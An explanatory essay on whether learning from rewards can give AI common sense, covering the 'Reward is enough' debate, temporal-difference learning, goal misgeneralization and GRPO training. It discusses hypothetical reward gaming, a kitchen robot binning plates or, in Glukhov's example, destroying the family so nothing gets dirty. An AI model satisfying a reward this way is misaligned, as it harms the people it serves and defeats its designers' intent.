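# Can learning from rewards and punishments give AI common sense?

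## What reward learning is and what common sense means

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores how well it is doing, and gradually changes its behaviour so that the total of those numbers grows. Engineers have used it to build champion players of board games and, more recently, to finish the training of chatbots. Researchers disagree about how far the method can go, including whether a system that learns from a score could acquire common sense. Common sense here means knowing what nearly every adult knows about plates, doors and other people, and acting accordingly.

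*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness, as judged by a person who checks occasionally. Suppose the sink is full of dirty plates after dinner. The robot can wash them, which is slow and fiddly, or throw them in the bin. Either way, the kitchen will be clean when the person checks. Will the robot learn not to throw the plates away?

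Silver and colleagues expect a robot that pursues cleanliness to develop perception, memory, language and even enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could just as well meet the same goal by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, so that nothing gets dirty again.

### The robot and its reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent that responds to those actions. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part of the robot as the agent, so even its arms and cameras belong to the environment, along with the sink, the plates and the toddler.

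The agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as closing a gripper. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. A negative reward is a punishment. Mathematically, rewards and punishments differ only in sign, although in animals pleasant and unpleasant outcomes work through different brain mechanisms. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Silver and colleagues write the choice as A_t = α(H_t), where the action A_t at time t depends on H_t, the whole history of observations and actions so far.

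Learning means changing the policy to get as much reward as possible over time. The designer must choose whether to measure that reward as a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try actions and see what reward they bring.

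Suppose the inspector awards 10 points for a clean kitchen and the robot loses 1 point for every minute of work. Washing the plates takes thirty minutes, for a total of −20. Throwing them away takes two minutes, for a total of 8. A robot that has tried both will settle on throwing them away. Looking further ahead doesn't obviously change this, because a kitchen without plates gets less dirty the next day.

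The robot will learn to do better only if losing the plates lowers its reward. The designer could deduct 50 points for each missing plate, or the inspector could open the cupboard, find it empty and mark the robot down. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow a person to supply the reward, which suits goals too vague to write out in advance. Much of the dispute over reward and common sense is about how much correction a realistic world provides on its own and how much someone has to foresee.

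Glukhov thinks somebody has to foresee nearly all of it. When a new kind of utensil, a parakeet or a toddler joins the household, a person must check that the old constraints still work and write new ones if they don't. The punishment for missing plates, for instance, wouldn't stop the robot from breaking a vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. According to the paper, an objective that specifies only one task in a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of that environment.

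### From puzzle boxes to algorithms

The idea of learning from reward is much older than computers. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes with food in view outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, claw at a string and push a bar. The cats first escaped by accident while scratching and biting. Over repeated trials they escaped faster, in one example going from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike later stated a "law of effect": an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The law thus ties what the animal learns to the situation in which it learned it.

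B. F. Skinner extended the study of rewarded behaviour with a chamber in which an animal pressed a lever or key for food. But a reward can only strengthen something an animal already does. When Skinner and some colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak, they waited a long time without seeing a swipe to reward. So they began rewarding anything that faintly resembled one, even a look at the ball, and then rewarded only closer and closer approximations, a method Skinner called shaping. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box.

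Another early experiment suggested that animals learn a fair amount with no reward at all. In 1929 the psychologist Blodgett let rats explore a maze with no food in it, and they seemed to learn little. But once food appeared at the end, they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have been learning the layout all along. The psychologist Edward Tolman took results like this as evidence that a rat builds a map of its surroundings and uses that map when it has a reason to.

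In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from "pleasure" and "pain" signals, and other people built maze-solving devices. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto did the most to develop the modern computational version of reward learning. They combined the psychology of trial and error with the mathematics of optimal control, a branch of engineering concerned with steering a system well over time. Their version replaces Thorndike's satisfaction and discomfort with a number. The agent also learns to predict future reward, so an action can get credit well before the reward arrives.

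Glukhov regards all this as behaviourism under a new name. Behaviourism is the school of psychology that explains conduct by an organism's history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues reject the label because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that Skinner, the most radical behaviourist, never denied internal states, only their importance. A present-day reinforcement learning agent can have a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, so it would be wrong to call such an agent a bundle of reflexes. Blodgett's rats seem to raise a more interesting question than the label does. They learned their maze before there was any food in it, which leaves open how much of an agent's understanding comes from the reward and how much from plain exposure to the world.

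### What common sense might be

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an early definition of common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which would reason with sentences in a formal language. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if, without prompting, it can draw "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from new information and what it already knows. For example, a kitchen program told that the plates are in the bin and that the family eats at seven should work out that there is a problem with dinner.

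McCarthy was wary of seeking common sense through trial and error. A machine could in principle generate arbitrary behaviours and try them out, but interesting behaviours are extremely rare. He added that decisive successes and failures come too seldom on difficult problems, a problem Skinner's pigeon also had, so the machine would need some notion of partial success. He preferred to first build a program that people can tell things to, and then let it learn from experience.

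A second tradition tests for common sense instead of defining it. In 1972 Terry Winograd, then working on programs that understand English, published this sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to be the councilmen. Change "feared" to "advocated" and "they" becomes the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using something else to decide who "they" are. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that readers know fearing violence from a group is a reason to refuse it a permit, whereas the group's own fear of violence rarely would be. With "advocated", the demonstrators' calls for violence would be a reason to refuse them a permit, but the councilmen's own calls for violence would not be a good reason to refuse anyone else.

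The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such pairs into a formal challenge. The program sees one sentence of each pair, picked at random, and must identify whom the pronoun refers to, so guessing scores 50%. At the first competition, in 2016, no system did much better than that. By late 2019 a language model had scored above 90%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people behind the challenge, concluded that solving the sentences is no substitute for commonsense reasoning after all. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow kind of puzzle. High scores on tests of common sense, including tests of reward-trained systems, therefore need closer scrutiny.

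DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took small children as a model for its Machine Common Sense programme. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, sets out two possible projects. One would learn by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and answer questions about the facts an average adult knows. The other would learn from experience and match the abilities of children from birth to eighteen months in three domains:

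- **Objects.** Things hold together, move along continuous paths, and move only when something touches them.
- **Agents.** People and other intentional actors have goals and pursue them efficiently. (This is the psychologists' use of the word, and has nothing to do with the agent in reinforcement learning.)
- **Places.** Surroundings have a layout that one can learn, remember and find one's way around.

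Psychologists measure this knowledge in babies by watching for surprise when an object seems to break one of the rules. Gunning proposes a similar test for machines, in which researchers show a machine possible and impossible events and see whether its predictions fail where a child's would.

No definition of common sense is generally accepted, and the existing ones emphasize different abilities. McCarthy's is about drawing conclusions from statements, while most milestones in Gunning's child-like project need no language. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, defines commonsense intelligence as the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, and argues that formal logic is the wrong tool for it because everyday inferences are guesses that a new detail can overturn. Someone who sees a picture of one monster chasing another infers menace and fear, then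 drops both on learning that the monsters are rehearsing a dance. A robot could follow a cup behind a box as well as any toddler and still completely fail McCarthy's standard, while a text-only program could meet that standard without being able to follow the cup. The accounts share, roughly, the idea of an everyday grasp of objects, causes and people, which nearly all adults have but seldom state, and which the kitchen robot seems to lack.

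### Context, values and common sense come apart

The robot might lack other things besides common sense. To treat the plates properly, it has to respond to context, meaning the features of a situation that change which action is right. For example, it can put paper plates in the bin but not china ones. It also needs behavioural values, which are learned standards of conduct such as not destroying other people's belongings to finish a job sooner. And it needs the common sense to see that the family will want to eat off the plates tomorrow. A system can have any one of these without the other two, though claims about what reward can teach often conflate them.

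AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing them, has only one part of common sense, which is adjusting to context. Its reward in Go was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues report that it learned to play safe when ahead, so its play depends on how the game stands. It has no standards of conduct beyond the rules and no knowledge of the physical world, such as the fact that a Go board can fall off a table.

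A robot that had been heavily punished every time it broke something would be careful with glass everywhere, including the glass over a fire alarm while the kitchen burns. It would have learned a good value, but it would know nothing about fires and couldn't tell when the situation overrides that value. Choi gives another example of a value that needs context. Helping a friend is generally good, but not if it means helping them spread fake news.

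Common sense by itself is easiest to find in a system that only gives answers. Choi and colleagues built COMET, a program that takes a description of an event and predicts related facts, such as what the people involved might want. When told that a man named Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET inferred that he might want to start a fire. It learned to do this from more than 1.3 million written rules and facts, with no reward for good conduct. COMET takes no actions, so it has no behaviour to adapt to circumstances or hold to a standard.

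Some measurements suggest that an AI system can have knowledge without values, at least in older systems. Choi reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, judged simple ethical situations with 52.3% accuracy, while Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements, scored between 80% and 92%. GPT-3 could write coherent paragraphs about everyday life, so its fluency did not give it moral judgement. But Delphi learned from examples rather than rewards, so the comparison does not show whether learning from rewards would have closed the gap.

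The GPT-3 model in that comparison had gone through only the first of the two stages developers use to build today's language models. In that stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human-written text. Pretraining involves no reward, but a model can better predict how a story about a dropped plate continues if it has learned that plates break. In the second stage, reward training, developers treat the model as an agent. The user's request is its observation, the text it writes is its action, and it then receives a reward. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer, and is then called a verifiable reward. For politeness, helpfulness or good judgement, it usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that has learned from human judgements to score behaviour. Training makes high-scoring replies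 more likely. Most current evidence about reward and common sense comes from models that have gone through both stages, so it is hard to interpret. If a chatbot advises against throwing out the dirty plates, it may have learned this in pretraining, or reward training may have taught it to use what it had read, and you can't tell which from the reply alone. Researchers can get clearer evidence by comparing one model before and after reward training, or by studying agents that have never been trained on text and learn from reward in simulated worlds. Some of these agents have taken tests designed for animals.

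## How rewards and punishments teach an agent to respond to context

A reward is a single number, so an agent can't tell from it alone which of its last hundred actions led to the reward, or which features of the situation made those actions right. The agent has to work out both from repetition, and how it does so largely determines which features it will learn to respond to.

### The update rule

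At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and adjusts. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the discounted sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, the return. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

The agent's return depends on future rewards, so the agent has to estimate it. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the return the agent expects from s onwards, where a state is the information the agent has about its situation. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent chooses its actions by these estimated values. A state may give no reward itself and still have a high value because good rewards usually follow it.

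After each step, the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The agent's previous state is s, its new state is s′, and r is the reward it got on the way. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move the old estimate. (Silver and colleagues use the same letter for the agent itself.) The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better-informed one, r + γV(s′), which includes one step of real experience.

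The textbook chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes a cleaning robot that heads to a dusty room, expecting plenty of reward, and finds the door locked. Suppose the corridor has a value of 8, standing at a locked door has a value of 1, the robot receives no reward on the way, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 8 = −7.1, so the corridor's value falls by 0.71, to 7.29, even though nobody punished the robot.

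An agent could instead wait for the final outcome and correct every estimate then, though a robot whose work never ends may have no final outcome. Sutton and Barto compare the two approaches using a commuter who expects a thirty-minute drive home. After twenty-five minutes, the commuter is stuck in a jam and expects to need another twenty-five. Someone who waits for the outcome can't revise the original estimate until they get home, whereas the temporal-difference rule immediately shifts it from thirty minutes towards fifty.

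### Credit assignment

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching orange juice. It gets the points when it takes the carton, but first it has to walk to the fridge and open the door. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to the reward is the credit assignment problem. A method that scores only whole attempts would credit everything the robot did along the way, including an unnecessary detour through the bathroom.

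The update rule passes credit backwards one step at a time. Suppose all values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first successful trip, the value of the open fridge rises to 5, because the juice came directly after it. The value of standing beside the closed fridge stays at 0, because the robot updated it before the open fridge had gained any value. On the second trip, the open fridge is already worth 5, so the value of standing beside the closed fridge rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. After more trips, the hallway gains value too.

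From then on, the fridge itself works as a signal. If the robot tries a new route and ends up beside the fridge, the jump in value produces a positive error, and the route gets credit before any juice appears. Sutton traces this idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one.

People can learn from safety signals too. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, Fisher and Urcelay (2024) let volunteers avoid an unpleasant outcome by pressing the space bar at the right moment. If they succeeded, a signal appeared instead. The signal came to reinforce avoidance by itself, although it had only ever meant that nothing bad was coming.

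To choose between actions, an agent can also keep action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but on a small fraction of steps it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never discover that it had underrated an action.

### The wet floor

For example, a robot might carry things across a floor that is wet one day in five. It can move quickly or slowly. Fast trips earn more points, but on a wet floor half of them end in a crash, which brings a 10-point penalty.

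| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor (four days in five) | 2 | 1 |
| Wet floor (one day in five) | 2 or −10, average −4 | 1 |
| Average over all days | 0.8 | 1 |

A robot that can't sense wetness can learn only from the bottom row. Going fast averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8, and going slowly earns 1, so it learns to go slowly every day. A robot that can sense wetness keeps a separate pair of action values for each kind of floor. It learns to go fast when the floor is dry and slowly when it is wet, which averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Nobody told this robot that wet floors are slippery. It learned to treat wet and dry floors differently because doing so earns 0.8 more points a day than always going slowly.

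Sutton and Barto call problems like this contextual bandits, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Each choice affects only the immediate reward, but the best choice depends on a clue. Sometimes the clue helps only a little. In one of their exercises, two actions give rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 in one case and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other, and the two cases are equally likely. A player who can't tell the cases apart averages 0.5 whatever they do, while one who can tell them apart can average at most 0.55.

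How often the floor is wet also matters. If it were wet one day in twenty, a robot without a sensor would learn to go fast despite occasional crashes, averaging a reward of 1.7. A sensor would raise that average by only 0.25, to 1.95. So how strongly rewards push an agent to learn a distinction depends on how much the distinction changes the reward, and how often. If the colour of the robot's bucket never affects its reward, rewards won't teach it to treat red and blue buckets differently. This is a problem for learning common sense this way, since a lot of everyday knowledge concerns things that rarely go wrong.

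Animals learn this kind of distinction from punishment too. The review *Avoidance learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo in which dogs had learned that one tone came before a shock and another meant no shock. The dogs jumped a small barrier after the first tone and held back after the second.

### Learning the wrong feature

The robot might also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies wetness. If a caretaker puts out a yellow sign every time the floor is wet, the robot can get the same rewards by slowing down for the sign. Its rewards will look perfect until someone spills water and there is no sign.

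In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. The reward had been correct throughout, but with the coin always at the end, the agent earned the same points in training whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

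The game generates its training levels automatically, with different layouts and obstacles, and the agent coped well with new ones. But the position of the coin didn't vary enough. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent fail much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere.

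A little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear across a wider region, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so I would hesitate to call either choice a mistake, except relative to what the designer intended.

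Another test shows that an agent can keep valuing something after it stops being useful. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Keys had acquired value in the same way as the fridge, and the agent continued to pursue them for their own sake.

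A low test score alone doesn't prove that an agent has learned the wrong goal, since the agent might lack the skill to pursue any goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal, which it never uses in training. The agents that did badly on the true goal were still capable of pursuing the substitute. A designer who suspects a particular substitute can therefore build levels where the two goals require different behavior. If nobody has thought of the substitute, the environment has to produce such levels without being designed to.

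### What punishment does differently

In the update rule, a punishment is a negative r. Punishments differ from rewards in how they affect what the agent does next. An agent that overrates an action will take it again and discover the mistake, but it will avoid an action it underrates and may never learn that its estimate was too low.

Suppose the owner covers the floor with a non-slip coating, so that fast trips earn 2 even in the wet. The robot still estimates −4 for going fast on a wet floor and 1 for going slowly, so it goes slowly. It earns the 1 point it expected, so it has no error to correct. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds it in a simple simulated reward learner, which gets stuck with a safe option if it gives too much weight to recent results or explores too little.

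A better learning rule may not prevent excessive pessimism. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* models learners that follow the best possible strategy, and a substantial share of them still become too pessimistic, while very few become too optimistic. A more optimistic rule would lower their average reward, because finding out whether a danger has passed can lead to large losses.

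The evidence from people is more mixed. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to draw balls from two bags with identical contents. They first showed the volunteers twelve draws from one bag and four from the other, to make one bag seem better. When the volunteers could only win money or get nothing, the false impression didn't last. When they could only lose money or get nothing, there were signs that it did. But earlier experiments that combined gains and losses had found that false impressions lasted when good outcomes were common, apparently because people settled too early on the bag they liked.

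Avoidance can also keep an agent from learning which context matters. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studies "learning traps", stable false beliefs that survive extensive experience. For example, if blue squares lose a point and every other object earns one, someone who loses a point on a blue square may start avoiding everything blue and never discover that blue circles are fine. People who saw only the outcomes of their own choices tended to attend to either color or shape, while those who saw the outcomes of all the options tended to attend to both.

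*Computation in Psychotherapy* raises the reasonable objection that avoidance is rarely total. An anxious person will sometimes meet the feared situation anyway, nothing terrible will happen, and the fear should slowly fade, provided the person allows for the possibility that the situation was safe. The same goes for a robot that sometimes acts at random, but the correction can be very slow. If the robot makes one trip a day and picks its speed at random on 10% of trips, half of those picks are fast, and a fifth of days are wet, it will go fast on a wet floor about once in a hundred days. With α at 0.1, it needs eighteen such trips to raise its estimate from −4 to above 1, which takes about five years. If the owner switches off random choices after training, the estimate won't recover at all.

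The size of a penalty matters too. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each trip unless it breaks something, which happens on one trip in fifty. With a penalty of 20 for a breakage, trips average 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58 points, so the robot should keep working. With a penalty of 100, they average 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 points. Standing still earns 0, so a designer who sets the penalty this high to be safe gets a robot that learns to do nothing.

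The same penalty can produce different amounts of caution. Sutton and Barto describe a simulated walk beside a cliff, with −1 for each step and −100 for falling off. Two agents learn the walk, and both move at random 10% of the time. One uses Q-learning, a rule that values each action as if the agent will always choose the best action afterwards. It learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and sometimes falls off. The other uses Sarsa, which values each action according to what the agent actually does next, including random moves. It learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more reward during training.

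### Learning with and without a world model

So far the robot has learned only what its actions are worth. This is called model-free learning, because the agent stores values or a policy but doesn't predict what the world will do. The resulting behavior is a bit like a habit. The agent chooses actions quickly, but it needs a lot of experience to learn and adapts poorly when circumstances change.

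A model-based agent also learns a world model, and plans by predicting the next state and reward for each action. In the non-slip coating example, the model-free robot must go fast on the wet floor many times before its estimate recovers. A model-based robot that has learned elsewhere how the coating affects grip could predict that it won't slip, and speed up on the first wet day.

The model can also learn from observations unrelated to reward, by correcting its errors in predicting what the camera will show. This is one possible explanation of how Blodgett's rats learned their maze without food. Reward alone teaches only distinctions that change reward, as in the wet floor example, but an agent that also learns to predict its surroundings can learn other distinctions and use them when they start to affect reward.

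A world model is useful only if it is reasonably accurate, and an agent that plans with an inaccurate one can be confidently wrong. Sutton and Barto note that model-free methods can have the advantage when building an accurate model is the hard part.

An agent that learns values directly from rewards can reach the same answer as one that builds a model of its environment. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with eight short records of an unknown process. In one, the process goes from state A to state B and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The only visit to A earned nothing, so one estimate of A's value is 0. But A led straight to B, and six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward, so a better estimate is probably ¾. If an agent applies the temporal-difference rule to these records over and over, it arrives at ¾, the same answer it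 would get by building a model of the process.

### Rewarding a language model

Developers train language models on the same principle. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this network is often as large as the language model. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing each answer's score with the group's average.

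Suppose the prompt is: "Pencils come in packs of 12. How many packs must I buy to get 30 pencils?" The model writes four answers: 2.5, 3, 2 and 2.5. A program gives 1 point for the correct answer, 3, and 0 for the others. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58.

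Training then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) gives the direction of this change for one prompt as the sum of A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt) over all the answers. Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise it. A positive advantage A moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Developers also limit how much one batch of answers can change the probabilities, and many add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

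Dividing by the standard deviation σ can make small differences in score count as much as large ones. If a reward model scores four answers 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.1, their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 10, 0 and 10. Some researchers leave the division out, as *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

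If all four answers get the same score, whether they were all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from that prompt because, as with the bucket colour, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

Credit assignment is cruder here than it was for the robot at the fridge. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, or piece of text, in an answer. If the model reasons badly and reaches 3 by luck, training reinforces the bad reasoning along with the result. Over many prompts, bad reasoning should fail more often than good reasoning, so training should favor good reasoning on average. Developers can also score each step of an answer if they have a way to judge it.

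The pencil question needs a small piece of common sense, that shops don't sell half a pack. But a model could earn full marks on questions like it by always rounding up. To make rounding depend on context, the training set would also need questions such as how many hours it takes to cycle 30 kilometres at 12 kilometres an hour. The answer is 2.5, so a model that always rounds up would earn no marks.

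## The argument that a rich environment turns reward into general intelligence

A robot that can sense a wet floor learns to slow down on it because slowing down earns more reward. A family kitchen contains thousands of distinctions like this, far more than a bare room. David Silver and three colleagues, including Richard Sutton, argue that a good enough learner in a rich enough environment would have to master so many of them that it would become generally intelligent. All four worked at the AI company DeepMind, where Silver led the work on AlphaZero.

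Their argument has three steps:

1. To earn a lot of reward in a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities.
2. Whatever behaviour earns the most reward there must therefore show those abilities.
3. A powerful agent that learns by trial and error can come close to that behaviour.

The first two steps support what they call the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities can be "understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They present the last step only as a conjecture. They give no theoretical guarantee on how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails. (The older reward hypothesis, that a single number can express every goal, is a separate claim.)

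### Squirrels, crocodiles and pebbles

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose brain acts to keep hunger low. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them in wind and rain, decide where to bury them and remember the places later. It also helps to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel isn't rewarded directly for memory or bluffing, but it needs both to keep itself fed. In the same way, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness has to recognise a fork despite glare, clutter or a crust of old food.

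Another example is an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. This seems to need no intelligence, since the agent could just walk along a beach picking pebbles up. But to collect as many as possible, it would help to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to join in, use vehicles, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, and perhaps build a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximised its survival time instead of its food would need much the same eyes, paws and memory.

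In this argument, context matters because it changes how harmful a mistake is. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse when you are swimming than when you are walking. A program that learns to label photographs is penalized equally in both cases, whereas an agent that learns from reward has a reason to look more carefully when it is in the water.

Silver and colleagues treat other people as part of the environment too. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids some punishments, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets things brought to it. They also think an agent might become adaptable through one long life in a complicated world, without practising on many separate tasks. A fruit-eating animal, for example, meets a new tree every day and may also have to cope with an injury or a drought, so it can't rely on memorising.

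Silver and colleagues mention common sense only once, in a list with memory, imagination, creativity and emotions, and encourage the reader to consider how such abilities might serve reward. For example, a kitchen robot that knows a cup still exists behind the cereal box will find it and wash it sooner, and one that knows what toddlers do will move a glass away from the edge of the table. But a lot of common sense hardly ever affects reward. Nearly every adult knows not to store petrol in the oven, though very few learned this by trying it, and a kitchen robot might work for decades without needing to know it. So the argument gives a decent reason to expect common sense about things that often affect reward, and much less reason to expect it about things that rarely do.

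### What earning the most reward takes

Silver and colleagues write that any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This is close to true by definition. If collecting the maximum number of pebbles requires understanding tides, then any agent that collects the maximum understands tides. But real agents fall short of the maximum, and a large gap in understanding can reduce reward only slightly. Suppose an agent gathers 950 pebbles a day by raking the same stretch of beach, and would gather 1,000 if it understood tides. It already gets 95% of the possible reward, so nobody could tell from its score that it doesn't understand tides.

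Glukhov offers his robot that destroys the family as a refutation of this step, but I think the example challenges the robot's conduct rather than its intelligence. Permanently removing every source of mess from a household would take a lot of perception and planning, since the family would presumably resist. A robot that managed it would be intelligent and monstrous, which is compatible with the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues argue that reward produces abilities, and say very little about whether it produces decent conduct. The robot could know that the family will want plates tomorrow and still have no behavioural value that makes it keep them.

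Throwing plates in the rubbish bin is a bigger problem for the argument than the massacre, because it takes less skill than washing them. The robot needs no delicate grip and doesn't have to judge whether a glass is spotless. If an agent has an easy way to score well, it can do so without learning much, however detailed its environment is, so the amount of detail is a poor guide to how much the agent will have to learn.

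Glukhov doesn't expect trial and error to close such loopholes, and calls it absurd to hope that a robot will learn a rule like "thou shall not kill" that way. The objection is hard to dispute for mistakes that are unacceptable even once. It is less convincing for broken dishes, because dishes are cheap and a robot could break thousands of them in a simulator before it enters a kitchen.

### Does the argument explain anything?

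The data scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks the paper is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he points out that it treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and measures success at goals by reward. The claim that maximising reward produces intelligence then amounts to saying that achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In his view, the paper offers no specific evidence, and only observes repeatedly that when something has solved a problem, the solution is consistent with the problem having been solved.

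The objection that the hypothesis is empty is partly fair, because almost any behaviour can be described after the fact as maximising something. Silver and colleagues concede a version of this when they note that a designer could always choose a reward to induce a particular behaviour, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. But they claim something much stronger, that abilities will arise from rewards nobody chose for that purpose. This claim has content if someone fixes the reward in advance. For example, the prediction that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles will learn about tides could easily turn out to be false. It is much harder to test the claim that a squirrel remembers its nuts because memory serves its hunger, since the squirrel already has its memory.

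Silver and colleagues also argue that reward provides a better kind of explanation. A theory that treats recognising crocodiles as a separate task can describe how an animal does it, but a theory based on reward also explains that the animal does it to avoid being eaten.

Roitblat worries that such stories are too easy to make up, and borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Arches like those of St Mark's in Venice always leave roughly triangular spaces between them. The spaces at St Mark's are finely decorated, so a visitor might suppose that the architect designed the arches to make room for the decoration. An animal could likewise have abilities that never brought it any reward. Testing this would mean changing the reward and seeing whether the ability still develops, which is difficult with squirrels but quite possible with artificial agents.

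Both critics see behaviourism in the paper. Roitblat recalls Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain speech by reward, and the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on it. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's theory implies that some feature of the painting prompted a remark that had earned reward before. But the person could just as well have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner couldn't identify the feature responsible for any of these remarks. Glukhov matches behaviourism's stimuli to the states of reinforcement learning, its responses to actions, and its reinforcement and punishment to reward. He also finds the claim that language arises from the pursuit of reward very similar to Skinner's explanation that speech helps people cooperate and benefit from what others have learned.

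The reply that reinforcement learning agents have an internal state is partly convincing, since Glukhov himself quotes the view that behaviourism declined mainly because it tried to explain behaviour without referring to inner mental activity. But the reply doesn't answer Chomsky's objection to explanations that can fit whatever happens, because adding an internal state only makes such explanations easier to produce.

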